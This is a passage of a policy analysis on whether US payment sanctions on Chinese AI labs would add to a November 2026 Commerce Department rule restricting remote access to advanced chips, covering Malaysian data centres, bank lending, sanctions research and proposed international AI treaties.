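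Threats also lose force if the Treasury never carries them out. Raufoglu's *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?* cites sanctions experts who said the campaign against Iran could work only if Washington acted on its warnings. If Beijing became confident the United States would never cut off ICBC, it could tell the bank to handle a leading lab's payments. The regulator's caution in April suggests that Beijing was not yet that confident.

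Both arguments are right, but about different targets. Fear of retaliation is a poor reason not to sanction a start-up or the resellers of false accounts. The risk from blocking one leading lab looks tolerable, though the United States could lose the AI talks as a result. Sanctioning a major Chinese bank to stop a lab from renting foreign computing would be far out of proportion, because rent of $630 million a year equals less than 0.2% of an average state bank's dollar assets.

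The United States could avoid much of this danger by threatening the landlord and its bank in Malaysia instead. Neither is Chinese, and both need dollars far more than they need one tenant. China would still object, and might sue or penalise a landlord that had assets in China. But it would find it harder to justify a new rare earth embargo over a Malaysian company's decision to end a lease.

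## Would payment sanctions slow AI development or help enforce limits on it?

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The new Commerce Department rule makes data-centre operators and their chip suppliers responsible for compliance, whether customers pay in dollars or yuan. Payment sanctions on AI labs would add to this direct limit on computing, so they are worth their risks only if they can do something the rule can't.

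### The November rule

The Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese lab that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent thousands of them in Johor, Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who ships advanced chips knowing that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies a significant volume of computing. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world and to any customer whose ultimate parent company is Chinese, so a lab can't escape it by founding a new subsidiary, as companies on the Entity List have often done. Officials will judge applications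 case by case, and systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip power. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) equates that to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. The rule adds together data centres that work as a single system, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting one large training run among several linked buildings. An operator that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese lab.

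The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

Operators that already serve Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". This threat is the weakest part of the rule, because an operator that needs no more American chips has less to fear from losing access to them. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the department's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals could be challenged.

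According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The Treasury runs the dollar sanctions and could have proposed them, but it chose a control on chips, at least as a first step.

### The reported delays

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. People familiar with the company told reporters that it had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but that interval could grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so the successor might not arrive until the middle of 2027.

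These are forecasts by unnamed insiders, made a week after the rule took effect. Z.ai's delay is also partly due to American companies' defences against distillation, which had already slowed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to one of the insiders cited by The Business Times. A lab that is short of computing power can still improve its products. Z.ai, for example, has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

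The effect on data centres is easier to see. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November. That is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but a month's movement in one index is weak evidence.

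Malaysia complied quickly. Its trade minister said that operators should follow the rule (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)), and the government advised them not to host or serve seven companies on US blacklists (CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026)). In 2024 Malaysian ministers had told the Treasury that they recognised only United Nations sanctions. Malaysia probably responded differently this time because it attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), and most of that investment is worth little without American chips.

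Even perfectly enforced sanctions would leave Chinese labs with most of their computing power. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate that rented foreign capacity makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could have reached 32% in 2027. Losing it would matter more than its share suggests, because the foreign chips are better. The leading Chinese chips she compares perform 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022.

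Some banned chips are also inside China. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached the country. Documents that Bloomberg obtained show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers of B300 chips there, but Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, far fewer than a lab needs to train a flagship model.

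### What payment sanctions would add

| | November computing rule | Payment sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every company with a Chinese headquarters or parent | Only the labs, operators or banks that the Treasury names or threatens |
| Does the currency matter? | No | Yes, unless the Treasury also threatens foreign banks |
| What a disobedient operator loses | Mainly future American chips | Bank accounts, loans and American customers |
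| Likely ways around it | Smuggled chips, small rentals, hidden ownership | Yuan, a minor bank, an intermediary |

Operators that already have all the chips they want are the most likely to defy the rule. Suppose a company in Thailand installed 5,000 Nvidia chips in 2025 and plans to rent them out until they wear out. A ban on future deliveries would hardly affect that plan. But if the company still owes $150 million to an international group of banks, a threat from the Treasury could make the banks demand repayment.

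Many operators in South-East Asia have this weakness. Garcia Herrero found that companies other than the main users own 84% of the region's data centres and pay for them mostly with bank loans. Banks from the region provide the largest known share of the syndicated loans, 31%, followed by European banks with 19% and Chinese banks with 12%. ByteDance, the largest Chinese tenant, is better protected because fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion (64%) of a loan to it, reportedly for data centres in the region.

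Banks also already have duties under the export rules, even without new sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) reminded them that no bank in any country may finance or service goods under US export controls if it knows that someone has broken the rules or is about to. Knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability", so a bank can't protect itself by not asking. This prohibition probably covers a loan to buy chips for an unlicensed Chinese customer. It is less certain to cover a bank that only passes on the monthly rent, because the guidance mainly concerns the sale and shipment of goods.

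The guidance is less demanding of banks than OFAC is. Banks are expected to review most payments only after they go through, and to refuse further business if they find unexplained warning signs. These signs include a customer refusing to say who will use the goods, and a payment due from a country of concern being switched at the last minute to come from somewhere else. A lab that hides behind a local company would often produce both.

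Bank reports can reveal such buyers. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Commerce Department and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, asked banks to report signs of export-control evasion, and a later notice extended the request to evasion anywhere in the world. According to Compliance Week, FinCEN analysed 333 of the early reports, nearly all from US banks, and found companies in third countries buying American goods for Russian customers. The reports record suspicions rather than proven violations, but they gave investigators names to pursue. The Commerce Department needs similar help to learn whether an unknown company in Johor is renting for itself or for Alibaba.

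But blocking a lab's dollar payments would destroy some of this evidence, because they would stop or move to yuan, and US investigators can't demand records of yuan payments as easily. If officials mainly want to find hidden clusters, they should let the dollar payments continue for a while and use what they learn to enforce the computing rule.

### An exporter and a lab funded at home

A simple formula shows how much the source of a lab's money matters:

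monthly computing = (funds − lost revenue) ÷ (price × (1 + sanctions premium))

"Funds" means the money a lab can spend on computing each month. The sanctions premium is what landlords, banks and intermediaries charge extra for dealing with the lab. Renting a B300 chip at $7.19 an hour costs about $5,250 a month.

Two hypothetical labs each spend $50 million a month on rented computing, enough for about 9,500 chips. One gets $20 million of this from foreign customers. The other gets only $2 million from abroad and nearly all its money from Chinese investors and customers. Sanctions then cut off all foreign revenue to both labs.

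| Sanctions premium | Exporter's chips | Home-funded lab's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before sanctions | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| 6% | 5,400 (down 43%) | 8,600 (down 9%) |
| 20% | 4,800 (down 50%) | 7,600 (down 20%) |
| 87% | 3,100 (down 68%) | 4,900 (down 49%) |

The 6% is the highest fee Russian importers reported paying intermediaries in 2024, and the 87% is how much Chinese exporters raised their prices on controlled goods sold to Russia. The 20% is invented. If the home-funded lab rents its chips inside China and pays in yuan, it should pay no premium, and it loses only 4% of its computing.

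The formula leaves out several things. The first is that a lab no longer needs computing to serve the customers it loses, and omitting this makes the exporter's loss look too large. MiniMax keeps about 18 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If the same is true of the exporter, and that cost is all computing, it was using $16.4 million of its $50 million to serve foreign customers. At a premium of 20%, the computing left for research and Chinese customers then falls by 26%, not 50%.

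Other omissions cause the formula to understate the damage. It assumes that some landlord will always rent to the lab if paid enough, but a landlord with American lenders may refuse at any price. It also leaves out investors, who might leave along with the customers and who matter more than customers to labs like MiniMax and Z.ai.

The formula also doesn't account for chips the lab already owns, rent it has paid in advance, or more efficient training methods. Nor does a model's quality fall in proportion to the computing used to train it.

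The November rule limits the number of chips instead of raising their cost. If both labs train in Malaysia and the operator gets no licence, both fall to a few hundred chips there, regardless of how much money they have or where it comes from. The rule does most harm to labs that train abroad, while payment sanctions do most harm to those that sell abroad.

### Published models and state money

Neither measure can recall a model after a lab has published its weights. Anyone can still copy Kimi K3 and run it, though with 2.8 trillion parameters it needs far more hardware than most companies own. Large cloud companies are therefore its natural hosts. In August 2026 Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Blocking sanctions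 on Moonshot would end any such payments and leave it with less money for its next model.

The Chinese government could replace lost revenue fairly cheaply. If a state fund replaced the $20 million a month that the imaginary exporter lost, the exporter could rent about 7,900 chips at a 20% premium. To rent all 9,500, it would need $30 million a month from the fund, or $360 million a year. AI companies in the city of Beijing alone raised about $14 billion in the first half of 2026, so the government could afford this for several labs. Money would help much less against the computing rule, since China can't yet make enough good chips at any price.

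Either measure would give labs another reason to use Chinese chips. In the short run, this would slow the labs down, because Huawei already sells all the AI chips it can make, and Garcia Herrero notes that SMIC's limited capacity must also serve phones and cars. In the long run, reliable customers would help Chinese chipmakers improve. A control that delays Moonshot by a year could leave the United States with less influence over Chinese labs in 2030.

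Sanctions might also change whom a lab works for. A Chinese lab that lost its customers abroad would depend more on the Chinese state, which might ask for military work in return for its support. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The lab would also have less reason to meet European safety rules if it no longer sold in Europe. No one has measured how strong these effects would be, and some Chinese labs would take military contracts anyway.

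A delay could still be valuable if governments and researchers used it to improve safety testing. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, so an extra six months between Moonshot's releases would be a large change. But the developers ahead of Moonshot are American, so slowing Moonshot would not delay the most advanced models, except perhaps by reducing competitive pressure on their developers.

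### Changing a lab's behaviour or taking away its computing

The best-known count of successful sanctions is by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They examined 204 attempts since the First World War and judged 34% at least partly successful. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and one for how much sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more.

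Sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases where the aim was a modest change of policy, and in about 30% where it was a major change such as replacing a government. If these figures apply to AI at all, a demand that Moonshot stop using false accounts is much more likely to succeed than a demand that China stop training advanced models.

Robert Pape, a political scientist, thought even these figures were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes, out of 115 cases, listed in an earlier edition of the book, and accepted only five. He argued that force or the threat of force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and that in eight more the target had never given in. Kimberly Elliott, who co-wrote the book, replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could succeed alone, while governments nearly always combine them with other pressure. Her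 point is fair, but it means the 34% figure doesn't measure what sanctions would achieve by themselves.

Both counts may leave out the easiest successes. A target that expects to give in has good reason to do so before sanctions begin, and the records often omit these cases. Daniel Drezner argued this in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) and found that American threats often won concessions without sanctions. Treasury Secretary Bessent's warning to Chinese labs in July 2026 might work this way. A lab could quietly end its distillation, and outsiders would see only that OFAC never acted.

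All this research concerns coercion, which succeeds if the target changes its behaviour, rather than denial, which succeeds if the target can't do what it wants. Most of the evidence on coercion is about governments, which will accept great losses over territory or national security. Banks and landlords yield much more easily. In 2024, Chinese and Turkish banks yielded to pressure over their Russian clients, while Russia itself conceded nothing.

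Payment sanctions on an AI lab would be most useful when they combine coercion with denial. The Treasury would coerce the company that rents computing to the lab, and that company's bank, so that the lab loses access. Neither Moonshot nor Beijing would have to agree. The approach requires only that a few dozen companies outside China fear sanctions. It fails if the lab can train on chips in China, and the pressure has to continue for as long as the government wants to deny the lab computing.

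### Could banks enforce safety limits?

If several governments agreed to ban training models above a certain size without safety tests, they would need a way to punish a lab that broke the ban, and blocking its payments is an obvious option. Governments already use banks this way against nuclear proliferation.

The main body for this is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, including China, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards. The task force sends experts to examine each country's laws and banks, and publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses and a "black list" of the worst. It can't fine anyone, but banks elsewhere treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion.

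Grey-listing can be costly for a country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimated that grey-listed countries received less foreign capital, with an average drop equal to 7.6% of GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries were quicker to pass laws against terrorist financing, though such laws are easier to pass than to enforce.

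Since 2012 the task force has also required countries to freeze the assets of people and companies that the UN Security Council names for helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. China and Russia have vetoes on the Council. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the UN expert panel that had monitored the sanctions on North Korea. The task force's 2019 review gave China the lowest rating for its effectiveness in stopping the financing of such weapons. North Korea has continued to build nuclear weapons, partly funded by stolen cryptocurrency.

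Banks enforcing payment sanctions on AI developers could compare a customer's name with a list, but they couldn't tell from a $10 million payment whether a lab had tested its model for dangerous abilities. The same payment for rented computing could cover a forbidden training run or a month of customer service. Some technical body would have to inspect the lab or the data centre first, and the banks would only carry out its decision.

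### Certificates and draft treaties

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international AI organisation that would certify countries rather than individual labs. It would check whether Malaysia, for example, had adopted the agreed safety rules and enforced them on companies there. Other governments would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting AI chips to it. The proposal is modelled partly on the Financial Action Task Force and the bodies that audit countries' aviation and shipping safety.

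Governments could add payment restrictions to this scheme as a secondary penalty. Banks in certified countries would refuse to process payments for large amounts of computing in uncertified ones. They would only need to check where the data centre was and whether that country had a certificate, which is far simpler than judging a model. But the restrictions would hurt careful labs in uncertified countries as well as careless ones. And if China remained outside the scheme, its banks could still pay its data centres.

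Draft AI treaties give financial penalties a small role. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban the largest training runs and require countries to register computing clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Members could respond to violations in stages, from milder steps such as economic sanctions to sabotage or military force against data centres. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that relies on audits and would let a network of national AI safety institutes order a lab to pause. The Council of Europe's AI convention, an actual treaty that opened for signature in 2024, has no sanctions.

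Bank records could help enforce some of these limits better than others. A lab that rents 10,000 B300 chips pays about $52 million a month, which investigators can find if they know where to look. Renting 16 costs about $84,000 a month, a payment that is hard to tell apart from many ordinary bills. A treaty with a limit that low would have to rely on tracking the chips themselves.

### One government or many

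The United States could quickly impose payment sanctions for AI safety on its own, without a treaty, and the main banks in Malaysia or Thailand would probably comply. But it has not placed comparable limits on American labs, so other governments would see the policy as help for American companies rather than a safety measure. Sanctions without wide support also tend to be evaded more, as the EU's were when it acted without the UN.

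Imposing sanctions jointly takes longer than acting alone and gives each major power a chance to obstruct. Countries would also have to agree on a definition of a violation, which is hard to write when the technology changes every few months. A smaller group could start, as the G7 did with money laundering. The countries that make advanced chips, host the large data centres and run the main financial centres are few enough to negotiate, but several of them would not want to choose between the United States and China.

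Payment sanctions would gain the most from China joining an agreement to limit AI. While China stays out, a lab that loses access to dollars can pay in yuan through CIPS, China's cross-border payment system, with its government's help. If China joined, its banks would refuse the lab too, leaving it with cryptocurrency, barter and small banks that Washington and Beijing were both watching. Payment controls would then be most effective against a company that both governments wanted to stop, such as a lab that had moved to a third country to escape their rules.
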